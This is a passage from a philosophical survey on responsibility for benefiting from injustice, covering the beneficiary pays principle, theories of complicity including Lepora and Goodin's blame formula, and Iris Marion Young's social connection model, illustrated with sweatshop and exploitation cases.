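If the friend never wanted the money, that is no defence by itself. Butt's principle applies to benefits that people did not ask for, and not wanting the 60 in her drawer only makes it easier to return. It would matter if the money had done her no good. Goodin and Barry say that a student who hated Harvard and gained nothing from it owes the rejected candidate nothing *as a beneficiary*. The 40 that she spent on drinks for strangers is like that, but the remaining 60 is cash, which keeps its value whatever she feels about it. Even if she sincerely placed no value on it, Barry and Wiens would still tell her to return it, since the owner has a claim to it. So her feelings matter at most to the 40 already spent, though her reluctance also protects her from Pasternak's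 extra charge, provided that she does not change her mind and keep the money.

It is much harder to put a figure on gains from exploitation. Barry and Kirby, in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* (2017), discuss what we should compare a beneficiary's position with. Butt compares it with how people would have fared if all their dealings had been just and consensual, which is much like the baseline that fitted the housekeeper's loss. Suppose the old man pays his housekeeper 500 a month when a fair wage would be 900, and paying it would have left him 400 less to send his son. The son has then gained 400 a month at her expense. Barry and Kirby point out that this test has difficulty with some white businesses in South Africa, which said they would have done better without apartheid. It still seems right to ask them to give up what they earned under it. Barry and Kirby suggest that we may sometimes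 have to count a benefit simply because the injustice produced it, without comparing it to anything else.

### Gains from injustice as luck

In *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, Knight (2013) thinks that the usual examples don't support the principle. Knight favours luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of risks they did not choose to take. On the island, B had good luck and C had bad luck, and neither brought it on herself. That is enough to explain why B should help C, whether the luck came from a crime or from the weather.

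Knight adds two people to the story to separate the two views. One is a bystander who is as well off as the beneficiary because she was born with valuable talents. The other is as badly off as the victim because she was born without any. Under the beneficiary pays principle, the bystander has no special duty and the untalented woman has no special claim. A luck egalitarian treats the bystander like the beneficiary and the untalented woman like the victim.

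The sums change as well. Suppose that the thief's friend, the owner and a stranger each had 1,000. The friend then received the 100 stolen from the owner, and the stranger lost 100 in a storm, so they now have 1,100, 900 and 900. If the friend repays the owner, only the stranger is still short, with 900. If we instead cancel out everyone's luck, each should have about 967. The friend would then pay about 133, which is more than she received, and the owner would get only about 67 of it.

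Robert Huseby, as Duus-Otterström reports, makes a related objection that doesn't rely on equality. He thinks the mere fact that one act caused both the gain and the loss is a "quite superficial reason" for Clare to favour Bob. She might as well toss a coin, or give Bob and David $50 each.

Barry and Wiens reply to Knight that luck egalitarianism can't explain why a beneficiary owes something to the victim of this wrong in particular, and that it treats every lucky gain alike. They imagine two people who meet in a café while sheltering from a terrorist bombing and go on to build a very profitable business. The pair gained through luck that came from a crime, but it seems far-fetched that they owe the injured anything special. Goodin and Barry add that we object less when people keep the benefits of an innocent mistake. If a clerical error had got the man into Harvard, and nobody had lost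 by it, we would hardly insist that he give anything up.

The first reply will not persuade Knight or Huseby, who doubt that there is anything to explain, but it does show that the two views are separate and that someone could hold both. Duus-Otterström points out that a reason to favour Bob can be weak. It might only break ties, and if David were starving, Clare should help him instead. Butt also wrote for a world in which people mostly accept that everyone bears their own losses unless there is a special reason to shift them. Someone who accepts that arrangement and so rejects luck egalitarianism could still think that Clare should repay Bob.

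### Does keeping the gain do harm?

Barry and Wiens also deny that benefiting by itself creates a duty. They hold that an innocent beneficiary has a special duty to the victim, as a beneficiary, if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. The business partners in the café do not sustain the harm, since the injured would be no better off if the two had never met. If a thief gives someone a stolen car, the owner stays without it for as long as the recipient keeps it. The recipient also sustains the harm if the thief keeps the stolen car and gives her his old one, because the owner has a claim to its value.

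A person can also sustain a harm through an institution. In another of their examples, senior members of a law firm create conditions that make it systematically harder for women to win promotion. The men who benefit may not have noticed this. They still keep advantages that the firm gave them in violation of the women's claims against it, even though those advantages didn't belong to any particular woman.

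Barry and Wiens conclude that keeping the gain is a kind of contribution to the harm, which brings it closer to knowingly helping with a wrong, something we already blame people for. Their view also gives a workable way to distinguish the stolen car from the café, but it depends on what the victim has a claim to. If the housekeeper had a claim to a better wage, the son who keeps the difference is in much the same position as the person with the stolen car. If Ferguson is right that she waived that claim when she accepted the job, the son is keeping nothing that belongs to her. It is harder to tell whether a shopper who saves a little on a shirt is keeping something that belongs to the person who sewed it, because several firms stand between them.

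Haydar and Øverland, in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014), also argue that benefiting creates a strong requirement to give up the benefits only if further factors are present, and they identify three.

### Must the victim accept repayment?

Lippert-Rasmussen raises a newer objection in *The Benefits of Injustice and Its Correction* (*Journal of Political Philosophy*, 2022). According to Aarhus University, where he works, he examines the four best explanations of the duty not to benefit innocently from injustice and argues that they all prove too much. If they gave beneficiaries a duty to hand back their gains, they would also give victims a duty not to refuse them, which nobody thinks victims have.

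According to Butt, the friend undermines her condemnation of the theft if she keeps the 100. But if she offers it back and the owner tells her to keep it, he too has chosen not to undo the effects of the theft, so he seems to undermine his own condemnation of it. Yet surely he may refuse the money. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that we must either drop the duty or find a new explanation for it. He allows that innocent beneficiaries may have duties on other grounds, for example because they are usually better off than the victims.

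One reply is that the owner can waive the claim because it is his, just as a lender can forgive a debt without denying that it existed. Goodin and Barry do describe the victim as having an enforceable claim to the beneficiary's gains. But this reply works only if the duty rests on the victim's claim. It does not defend the charge of inconsistency, which would apply equally to anyone who could reverse a wrong without sacrifice. An owner who refuses the money does let the thief's plan succeed, so defenders of the argument from plans could instead say that he has some reason to take it back, but no duty.

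The objection adds to an older complaint that the principle lacks a sound basis. In *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, Lindstad (2019) examined three recent attempts to provide that basis and found serious problems with each.

### Opponents who profit

Some of the people who gain most from an injustice are fighting it. Unterreiner begins with the film *Thank You for Smoking*, in which a tobacco lobbyist accuses an anti-smoking campaigner of wanting a teenage cancer patient to die to increase the campaign's budget. Unterreiner also cites newspapers that oppose an unjust president and gain readers and advertising because of him. These people could have worked elsewhere, so they benefit voluntarily. If everyone has a duty to avoid benefiting from wrongs when they can, the campaigner should give up his salary and perhaps pay a penalty as well, which is absurd.

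Unterreiner's solution is that we act wrongly when we voluntarily accept the benefits of an injustice and intend to use the injustice primarily as a means to our own advantage. The campaigner in the film has no such intention, so he may keep his salary. Unterreiner then imagines a second campaigner, who celebrates each rise in teenage deaths in his private diary because donations follow, and who would not be entitled to his salary.

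The case is a problem for Pasternak's duty, but much less so for the other arguments. The campaigner's salary comes from donors who want fewer people to smoke. It was not taken from smokers, and by keeping it he does not sustain the harm to anyone. Goodin and Barry likewise set aside gains that merely follow from a wrong when the person who gained has not received what the wrongdoer took from the victims. Unterreiner's test also has trouble with indifference. The exacting son did not set out to use anyone's poverty and would have been just as pleased with a cheaper gas bill. He clearly acted for his own advantage, but it is less clear that he used the injustice as his means.

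### Whom people blame

Unterreiner's second campaigner seems worse than the first largely because of what he hopes for. Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012), in *Benefiting From Misfortune*, found that ordinary people judge this way. In four online experiments, participants read a short story about an investor and rated how wrong and blameworthy his action was. The psychologists combined the two ratings into a score from 1 to 9.

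In the first, 97 people read about a fund manager who bought catastrophe bonds. Sixty of them read that the bonds paid out if an earthquake struck a certain poor country, and one did. The other 37 read that the bonds paid out if no earthquake struck, and none did. In both stories, the manager could not affect whether an earthquake happened. The average blame score was 4.33 when he profited from the disaster and 2.35 when he profited from its absence. Participants also thought worse of his character in the first case, but that did not fully account for the extra blame.

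The second experiment tested whether people were just looking for someone to blame after reading about something bad. 200 American adults read about an investor who bet either that a company's shares would fall or that they would rise. The average blame was 3.68 for betting on a fall and 2.55 for betting on a rise. What the shares then did made no significant difference, and people blamed him for placing the bet even when he lost.

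The third experiment, with 116 participants, is the most informative. Some participants read that the manager's firm already stood to lose money if a hurricane struck and that he bought the same bonds only to cancel out that loss, so he had no reason to hope for a hurricane. They gave him a blame score of 2.26, against 4.78 when his profit depended on the hurricane. Ratings of how much he *wanted* the hurricane were also lower, at 2.72 against 7.35, and statistically they accounted for the difference in blame. Hardly any of the difference came from a belief that he had affected the weather.

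In the last experiment, 145 people read that the manager bought the bonds and sold them the next day because his firm needed cash. Those who judged the purchase of bonds that paid out after an earthquake gave it a blame score of 4.58, while those who judged the sale gave it 3.35, close to the scores for buying and selling the harmless bonds. If people had condemned the purchase only because they thought the manager was a bad man, they should have condemned the sale too. Inbar and colleagues conclude that people blame someone for putting himself in a position to hope for other people's misfortune, even if he neither causes nor intends it.

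This gives the beneficiary pays principle only limited support. Every investor in these stories chose his position, unlike the fortunate son or the thief's friend. The principle is about what an innocent person owes, but participants rated blame, and nobody asked them whether the manager should give his profits to the survivors. Even the highest average rating was a little below the middle of the scale. The results fit better with Goodin and Pasternak's claim in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* (2016) that even people who could not avoid a benefit may do wrong by forming and acting on certain intentions to profit from it.

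These experiments refute any claim that nobody would blame a person who neither caused nor intended a harm but, like any survey of intuitions, they can't show that the participants were right to blame the manager. A critic could say that wanting a hurricane harms nobody and that people confuse a nasty wish with a wrong act. Butt is similarly cautious about his story of the hedge. He uses it to look for a set of principles that fits our other beliefs about justice, and he says that it does not in itself prove the principle correct.

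## The view that knowing involvement makes a person complicit

Unlike the fund manager who bet on an earthquake, people who profit from low wages can often help bring about what they profit from. They may have suggested the arrangement, pressed for the savings or done some of the work. Philosophers call such people complicit, which means that they have a part in a wrong committed mainly by someone else, usually because they knowingly contributed to it. An innocent beneficiary who owes anything can settle the matter by giving up his gain, but we can blame a complicit person for his part in the wrong even if he gives up all his gain or never gained anything.

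Lewis would accept some of this, since he thought that the acquaintance who passed information to the burglars was guilty of his own part in the burglary. Christopher Kutz goes further and argues that a person can also be responsible for what the others did. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin stay closer to Lewis, but try to work out how much blame helpers deserve for their own part.

### Answering for what the group did

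Kutz (2000) begins *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, by observing that many of the worst harms of modern life come from collective action. Individual members of a group rarely make a difference to these harms. If people are accountable only for the effects they produce themselves, no member is accountable for the harm, and since a group consists only of its members, nobody is accountable for it.

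Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he considers inhumane and strategically worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed at home. Kutz still holds each of them accountable for the firestorm.

This verdict conflicts with two principles that most people find natural. According to the Individual Difference Principle, I am accountable for a harm only if something I did made a difference to whether it occurred. According to the Control Principle, I am accountable only for events I control. Kutz replaces both with the Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under this principle, I am accountable because I intentionally took part in the wrong that others did or the harm they caused, and I am accountable for everything we did together, "independently of the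 actual difference I make".

Kutz relies here on participatory intention, his term for an intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. Suppose I buy wine and you buy cheese for a picnic. The picnic explains why each of us went shopping. Only I can say "I did it" about buying the wine, so Kutz calls me its exclusive author. You and I can both say "We did it" about the picnic, so each of us is its inclusive author. In the same way, the airman flew to take part in the raid, so the raid is something he and the others did.

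We can blame the airmen without accepting Kutz's principle. The city would have burned without any one crew's bombs, but a crew whose bombs set fire to a street still helped to cause the destruction in the ordinary sense, even if other crews would have destroyed that street anyway. Kutz's principle matters more for a crew whose bombs all fell in an empty field. They caused none of the damage, so if they still share the blame for it, it must be because they took part in the raid.

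Kutz also thinks that people who join in can deserve different treatment. In another chapter of the book, *Complicitous Accountability*, he describes intentional participation as a threshold. Anyone who crosses it is accountable in some form, but the right response also depends on who is responding and their relationship to the wrongdoer. A survivor of the firestorm may have reason to react to an airman in a way that a distant reader does not.

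Employees are a harder case, because they often care little about their employer's aims. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may be sceptical of the company's goals, but Kutz thinks that working with it constantly is enough to make him a participant. He also imagines Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on a technology with likely military uses, in research that the Defense Department pays for. Miriam insists that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that we can't make sense of her work there without referring to the larger project.

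Pauer-Studer doubts that intentions can settle such cases. The same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, and people who expect blame will choose the more favourable description. Kutz argues that Miriam could not sincerely keep up hers, but some people are very good at rationalising and might do so easily. Pauer-Studer proposes that we look at the person's job instead. A basketball player can break a rule now and then, but if he rejects the rules altogether he is no longer playing basketball. Similarly, someone who holds a post in an institution accepts the aims and standards that define the post, whatever he tells himself about it. Pauer-Studer applies this to Konrad Morgen, an SS judge.

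This makes it easier to answer people who deceive themselves, but it suits some jobs better than others. A buyer hired to find the cheapest factory can't plausibly say his work has nothing to do with wages. His firm's receptionist probably can, since the standards of a receptionist's job don't cover how the firm finds its suppliers.

### Measuring a helper's blame

Kutz's principle is mostly a test of whether somebody is accountable at all. As Luban notes, Lepora and Goodin are more interested in how culpable that person is. Lepora worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organisation, and Goodin is the philosopher who wrote with Barry about the man whose father bribed Harvard.

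In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution that does or might help to cause a wrong that someone else commits. They distinguish it from two kinds of involvement that people confuse with it. People who literally cooperate in a wrong, they say, are more than complicit, because each is a co-principal and bears full responsibility for the result. The lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery are co-principals along with the men who carry the guns. People whose involvement has no effect on the wrong, such as someone who pardons it when it is wholly in the past, are not complicit.

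Keeping quiet about a wrong can be enough to make a person complicit, but it isn't always. Suppose I ignore a theft. I am complicit if the thieves count on my silence and steal again, but if my silence changes nothing, I may have behaved badly without being complicit.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin argue that a contributor to another person's wrong is complicit if he knows that he may be contributing and that the act is wrong, even if he does not want it to happen. They treat a contributor who could and should have known these things in the same way. "Could" limits the demand to what he was able to find out, and "should" limits it further to what deserved his time and effort. This is close to Lewis's better rule that only unavoidable ignorance excuses.

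They hold that blame for complicity depends on the badness of the wrong, the helper's responsibility for helping, the size of the contribution, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

| Symbol | What it stands for | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| CB | The helper's blameworthiness for complicity | The result of the sum |
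| BF | Badness factor | How bad the main wrong is |
| RF | Responsibility factor | How voluntary the contribution was (V), and whether the helper knew, or should have known, that he was contributing (Kc) and that the act was wrong (Kw) |
| CF | Contribution factor | How central the contribution was, how close to the wrong, whether he could reverse it, when he made it, and what part he had in planning the wrong or adapting to the plan |
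| SP | Shared purpose | How far the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strong they are, and how far they guide what he does |

The responsibility factor multiplies everything else. If V, Kc or Kw is zero, then RF is zero and so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a lot to the robbery but deserves no blame for it. Shared purpose is an added term, so a helper who doesn't care whether the wrong succeeds can still be to blame for his contribution, and he is more to blame if he wants it to succeed.

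Centrality is the most technical part of the contribution factor. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any situation close to the actual one. Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that would have been necessary on only some of the paths by which the wrong might have happened. For example, they count a back-up assassin who never fires, because the first assassin might have missed. Lepora and Goodin can therefore blame someone whose help turned out to make no difference.

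The exacting son is a worked example. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the parts fit together. Each factor ranges from 0 to 1.

- The father's exploitation of his housekeeper is a serious wrong but far from the worst, so BF is 0.5.
- Nobody forced the son to ask for money, so V is 1. His father had told him that household costs were the obstacle, so Kc is also 1. He had good reason to suspect that the cheapest help would be badly treated, so Kw is 0.8. Multiplying these is the simplest way to make sure that one zero removes all responsibility, and it gives an RF of 0.8.
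- His demand prompted the hiring, but his father chose the method and set the pay, so CF is 0.5.
- He wanted the savings and did not mind where they came from, so SP is only 0.1.

CB is then (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28, out of a possible 2.

If he had asked only for help with his rent and had never heard about the household costs, he would have contributed just as much, but Kc would be 0, and so would RF and CB. If he had instead hoped that his father would find somebody desperate, because desperate people are cheap, his actions would be the same. But if that hope raised SP to 0.6, CB would become 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68.

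The formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by the badness of the wrong. A boy who eagerly helps his friend steal a biscuit scores 1.01 if BF is 0.01 and everything else is 1. A driver who knowingly delivers the weapons for a massacre, and is indifferent to what happens next, might have a BF of 1, an RF of 1, a CF of 0.9 and an SP of 0, which gives him a score of 0.9. The boy shouldn't score higher than the driver, so anyone who uses the formula has to make SP smaller when the purpose itself is less bad. The formula is more useful for comparing helpers in the same wrong, as with the different versions of the son. It also leaves out character, which Luban found he could not ignore when he compared Moltke with Lösener.

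For Lepora and Goodin, a helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how blameworthy the main wrongdoer is. In one of their cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots the woman. Jim has done something worse than Sam did, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. If Sam's blame derived from Jim's, Jim's excuse would reduce Sam's blame too. Similarly, a small factory owner may pay workers badly because a large customer will otherwise take its orders elsewhere. This excuse is much weaker than Jim's, but even if it reduces the owner's blame, it doesn't reduce the customer's.

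### Complicity for a good reason

The score is also only a *pro tanto* judgement, meaning that it counts against a person but other considerations may outweigh it. Lepora and Goodin think that complicity is sometimes the right choice on balance. For example, an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. They would rather say that the agency contributes to a wrong for a good reason than that it does nothing wrong because it means well.

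Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the framework to a profitable business. They imagine a doctor at a fertility clinic that advertises "add-ons", treatments with little evidence behind them, which patients pay for on top of standard IVF. The board encourages doctors to use them routinely. He does not sit on the board and may not share its commercial aims, but he knows about the policy, nobody forces him to work there, and the clinic can't offer most add-ons without a doctor. Stanbury and colleagues conclude that he is complicit and owes some meaningful response. He could challenge the policy, reduce his part in it, or at least be open about that part while raising his concerns. Whether he is to blame all things considered depends on what he does.

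They use a different word, acquiescence, for the silence of a colleague who never uses add-ons but knows that others do. They think this colleague also has some responsibility to act. If the silence encourages the others, though, Lepora and Goodin would call it complicity as well.

### What the three sons did

Malmqvist and Szigeti are less concerned with degrees than with which of the people who gain from exploitation are exploiters themselves. They sort the three sons into different classes.

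The fortunate son, who neither helped nor knew, is an innocent beneficiary. The exacting son is a culpable contributor, because he could and should have foreseen the hiring. Malmqvist and Szigeti deny that he is an exploiter, and they test this against the main accounts of why exploitation is wrong. He did not offer the housekeeper an unfair wage, because his father set it. He did not take advantage of her need either, because a better wage would have removed that wrong and only his father could pay it. He does not dominate her, because he cannot hire or dismiss her.

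The same tests seem to clear the son at home, who doesn't set her pay either. Yet Malmqvist and Szigeti judge him an exploiter. They explain this with a theory of joint action, which is meant to explain how two people who go for a walk together differ from two strangers who happen to walk side by side. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, which sets three conditions for joint action.

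For two people to share an intention in Bratman's sense, each must intend the whole activity, including the other's part in it, and they must fit their plans together. The son intends his father to negotiate with the woman, since he has no money to pay her himself, and the father intends his son to find her and interpret. They must also respond to each other. For example, the son would urge the woman not to leave if someone else offered her better pay, and his father would pass on to her any new request the son made. All of this must also be out in the open between them, and it is. The two men are therefore exploiting her together, even if the son does not think of it as exploitation, because he only has to intend an arrangement that is in fact exploitative.

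The exacting son fails at least the first two conditions. He expects his father to find the money but has no intentions about how, and would have been just as content if his father had spent less on food or cancelled an expensive weekend away.

People can act together while doing very different tasks. If you buy the paint and scrape the walls and I apply the new coat, we have painted the house together. This undermines the common defence that a large company isn't exploiting workers because a separate firm makes the bargain with them. If the company and its supplier meet Bratman's conditions, the company is exploiting the workers too.

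### Does knowing contribution make someone an exploiter?

A critic could say that this lets the exacting son off too lightly and that he is an exploiter as well, because he knew enough about what his father would do, encouraged it and took the money.

Malmqvist and Szigeti answer with the example of a gun-shop employee who sells a gun to a man he is fairly sure will use it to kill. The employee is to blame for contributing to the killing, but he may not share the killer's aim, and he has not committed the murder jointly with him. So knowingly contributing to a wrong does not by itself make someone a partner in it. They add that if we call everyone who knowingly contributes or benefits an exploiter, we lose sight of the particular wrong the father does when he uses the woman's poverty to extract a gain from her.

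Malmqvist and Szigeti concede part of the objection, because the boundary depends on the theory of joint action. Kutz's theory requires much less than Bratman's. On his account, people act jointly if they intentionally contribute to a collective end that they conceive in overlapping ways, even if some of them are alienated from it and do not intend it to succeed. The father and son both aim to free money for the son, so Kutz's theory might make them partners. Malmqvist and Szigeti reply that someone who merely plays a part would still differ morally from someone who wants the joint plan to succeed.

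In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan offer a way to treat the boundary as gradual. They think shared intention, mutual influence and common knowledge each make a member of a harmful group blameworthy for more of what the others contribute. How much blame the member deserves is a separate matter. The exacting son influenced his father without sharing his intention, so on this approach he would be to blame for some of what his father did, but for less of it than the son at home would be.

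Lewis would object that neither son can be to blame for the father's act. Blomberg disagrees, arguing that one person can be fully, though not *solely*, blameworthy for what another freely and intentionally does. Lewis worried about one person becoming worse through somebody else's choice, but the son at home chose to help and intended his father's part as well as his own. We can therefore blame him for the joint exploitation without supposing that guilt passed to him through the family. The airman who disliked the raid and flew anyway is closer to the kind of case that worried Lewis.

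### What each son owes

The classes also affect what the sons must do for the woman. If the fortunate son owes her anything special, it is probably because he benefited. The other two owe her something because they are to blame, and people who reject the beneficiary pays principle can accept that.

Malmqvist and Szigeti think that the exacting son may have to give up the money he received, and quite plausibly has to pass it on to the woman. The son at home should make similar efforts, but he must also work with his father to put things right. If they could cooperate to exploit her, they can presumably cooperate to compensate her, and he should help his father do so if necessary. He should also admit that he shared his father's aims, and apologise for what they did together, not only for his own part. Malmqvist and Szigeti say that the exacting son has no joint action to apologise for. He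 could still apologise for telling his father to cut costs without caring how.

This does not mean that the son at home has to pay more. The exacting son received the cash, so he can afford greater compensation and may have to make the larger sacrifice, even though he is not an exploiter. The joint duty also has a practical advantage for victims, because if a workshop that underpaid its workers goes bankrupt, its partners still owe them redress.

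### People who intend no wrong

Young's account of structural injustice is a problem for this approach, because most of the people who keep an exploitative system going intend no wrong. Young describes a clothing trade in which thousands of legally separate firms may stand between the workers and the shops. If we look only for people who joined a wrongful plan, we will find few, and the system could continue even if they all stopped.

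The objection is strongest against Kutz, who largely accepts it. In *Problematic Accountability* (2000), the next chapter of his book, he discusses environmental damage that results from many small acts of pollution. No individual polluter makes a significant difference, and neither did any individual airman over Dresden. But the airmen were carrying out a raid together, whereas the polluters are not taking part in any collective act. Kutz calls harms of this kind unstructured collective harms and admits that the usual basis for his principle is missing. People who buy cheap clothes resemble the polluters, because they know that other people shop too but aren't shopping as part of a joint project.

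In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) proposes extending Kutz's principle from people who participate intentionally to people who participate knowingly, whatever effect they have. The extended principle would cover a clerk who keeps processing orders after learning what the orders are for. It is less clear whether the principle covers the shopper, because we would first have to say which group's wrongdoing the shopper participates in.

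Lepora and Goodin do not have this problem with intentions, because they do not require any. They blame the exacting son although he did not set out to exploit anybody. Their difficulty is different, because they define complicity as a contribution to somebody else's wrong. When a shopper buys from a firm that cheats its workers, the firm is the wrongdoer, and the shopper may be complicit to a very small degree. But the workers took those jobs because they had nothing better, and that may be the combined result of many people's ordinary decisions. If none of those decisions was wrong, there was no wrongdoing for anyone to contribute to. The badness factor measures a wrong that somebody has committed, so the formula can assess the shopper's part in the cheating but not in the lack of better jobs.

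If most participants are innocent, that may limit what the wrongdoers among them can be blamed for. *Being implicated*, a paper about when guilt over an outcome is fitting, gives an example in which a large group of people pour a boat-paint solvent into a lake after a normally reliable source tells them it is harmless. Adam pours in the same solvent, knowing that it contains a toxin. All the fish die, as they would have done without him. The paper concludes that Adam deserves indignation for his recklessness but not for the death of the fish. If the others had been reckless too, all of them could deserve indignation for the death of the fish, because their shared failure to take care would have poisoned the lake.

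By this reasoning, what we can blame an informed shopper for depends partly on what other shoppers know. If most of them could easily have learned how the people who make their clothes live but did not bother to, it may be fitting to blame them all for the result. If most could not have known, the few who did are in Adam's position.

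## The view that everyone in the system shares responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young thought that most people who take part in an unjust system, such as shoppers, are not to blame for it but still share a responsibility to help change it.

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, developed this view by thinking about the anti-sweatshop movement. Activists were handing out leaflets in front of Gap, Nike and Disney shops, calling on customers to take responsibility for the working conditions of the people who made the clothes. Some customers found this absurd because they thought the factories' owners and managers were to blame. Others thought the activists had a point, and Young wanted to explain what it was.

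### Why blame does not go far enough

Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. We look for someone whose action caused a harm, and who acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. Lepora and Goodin's formula follows this pattern. Young wanted to keep the model for managers who break labour laws, thugs who beat workers, and officials who look away. But she saw several difficulties in applying it to everyone who keeps the system going.

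One reason for not assigning blame is that nobody can trace most people's contributions. Young borrows an example from the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman. The American department store J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among several factories, which also sent pieces out to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. No one could say how the sale of one shirt affected a particular seamstress's pay.

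People also contribute without meaning to, and many have little room to act differently. A factory owner says he will lose his orders if he raises wages, and he may be right. The government of a poor country says it needs the jobs and can't afford enough inspectors to enforce its labour laws. Young thinks there is some truth in these pleas, although she won't accept them from rich countries that fail to enforce labour standards at home. Rejecting all such pleas would mean blaming people for things they could hardly have avoided, though accepting them all would leave nobody responsible.

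### The social connection model

The word "responsible" can also describe a duty without implying blame, as when a teacher is responsible for her pupils. Young's social connection model relies mainly on this sense. It holds that everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to work with others to change those processes.

Young drew partly on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that we have obligations to the people whose activity we take for granted when we act. Someone who buys a shirt takes for granted that strangers have sewn it. The buyer and the workers pursue their aims in the same system of cooperation and expect fair treatment from it, so each can make claims on the other. This gives a shopper a reason to care about a foreign factory, which Jaspers's idea of political liability did not.

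Young contrasts her model with the liability model in five ways.

| | Finding someone liable | Sharing responsibility through social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | We single out the culprits and so clear everyone else | Other participants remain responsible even after we have found the culprits |
| Normal conditions | We treat them as acceptable and look for a departure from them | We ask whether they are themselves unjust |
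| Past or future | We look mostly at a harm that is over | We look mostly at a process that will go on doing harm |
| Individual shares | We try to establish what each culprit did | Each person is partly responsible, but nobody can isolate their part |
| What to do about it | A culprit can pay compensation or serve a sentence alone | People can only meet the responsibility by acting together |

Sweatshops arise from normal conditions, including high unemployment and a fashion industry that spends lavishly on advertising. Nobody breaks a rule by conforming to these conditions. Because the process that produces sweatshops continues, activists rarely ask for a factory to close. Young expected that if one closed, two more would open elsewhere. Activists instead try to persuade other people, put pressure on governments and firms, or support a union.

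The workers share the responsibility too. They have the strongest interest in change and know the most about their factories. Young cites research suggesting that employers' inspection schemes often fail when workers have no real part in them. But workers who risk a beating for organising can do little without outside support, and some of that has to come from better-off people far away.

On this view, consumers do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes, as McKeown writes in *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016). Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame, because she thought people who feel accused become defensive and look for somebody else to accuse. That is plausible, but she supports it by citing other political theorists, not evidence of how people respond to leaflets. A shopper may well feel accused even if an activist carefully explains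 that nobody is accusing him.

### How much each person should do

Young ended her 2005 essay by admitting that nobody can work against every injustice they are connected to. In her book *Responsibility for Justice*, unfinished when she died in 2006, she gives four considerations to help people decide what to do.

| Consideration | What to ask | Example from the clothing trade |
|---|---|---|
| Power | How much can I influence the process? | A large retailer can change the terms it offers its suppliers, while one shopper can't |
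| Privilege | Does the system favour me, and could I easily bear a change? | A well-paid shopper enjoys low prices and could afford higher ones |
| Interest | Do I have a stake in ending the injustice? | Workers suffer from it and know most about it |
| Collective ability | Do I already belong to a group that could act? | Students can put pressure on their university, which buys clothing in bulk |

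Young treats profit as part of privilege. According to Marin (2024), in *Structural Responsibility*, Young gives three reasons why privileged people have a greater responsibility: they benefit from the injustice, most of them have more power to affect it, and they would sacrifice less by acting. Only the first is about profit. On Young's view, gaining from the system adds to a responsibility that people already have because they take part in it, whereas under the beneficiary pays principle the gain is the source of the duty. The size of the gain does not limit the responsibility either. Butt would ask the fortunate son to hand over what he gained, while Young would ask him to join others in changing the conditions that made the housekeeper so cheap to hire, a task he could not complete by paying money.

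It is less clear why benefiting should matter once we have allowed for how much power people have and how easily they can bear the burden. Suppose two people are equally rich and influential, but only one owes her money to sweatshops. Most of us would probably expect more from her. Young agrees, but her model does not explain why, and we may have to turn to something like the beneficiary pays principle. The three reasons also do not always apply together. A cleaner who buys the cheapest shirt in the shop benefits from low factory wages, but she has little influence and could not easily pay more.

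Nobody can score themselves on the four considerations as they might on Lepora and Goodin's factors. Young thought that people can decide how to meet the responsibility, much as parents must raise their children well but can choose how to do it.

### Can people neglect it forever?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that this responsibility can't stay free of blame. If a person ought to do something about an injustice and never does, at some point they are guilty of not having done it. Nussbaum thinks this follows from what "ought" means.

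Young said we may criticise people who do nothing, or who do something useless, as long as we don't blame them. But this distinction is hard to maintain. If criticism only means advice, like a coach's correction of a swimmer's stroke, it seems too mild for a rich man who has ignored the problem for twenty years. If it means more, it begins to look like blame.

Someone could defend Young by saying that this responsibility exists only in the present, so it always concerns what we should do now. This is consistent, just as "tomorrow is Sunday" can be true on Saturday and false the next day. But it would mean that a person could fail in her responsibility every day of her life, and it would never be true afterwards that she had failed in it.

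Young would do better to concede that we can become guilty by neglecting our responsibility for structural injustice. The new head of a failing company is not to blame for its losses, but he is to blame if he does nothing about them for years. Young mainly wanted to show that this responsibility doesn't come from guilt, and that can still be true if she makes the concession. *Complicity in Structural Injustice*, a conference paper on Young and Nussbaum, similarly concludes that people who take part in an unjust structure without working for reform are usually guilty of failing in a political duty but not of complicity.

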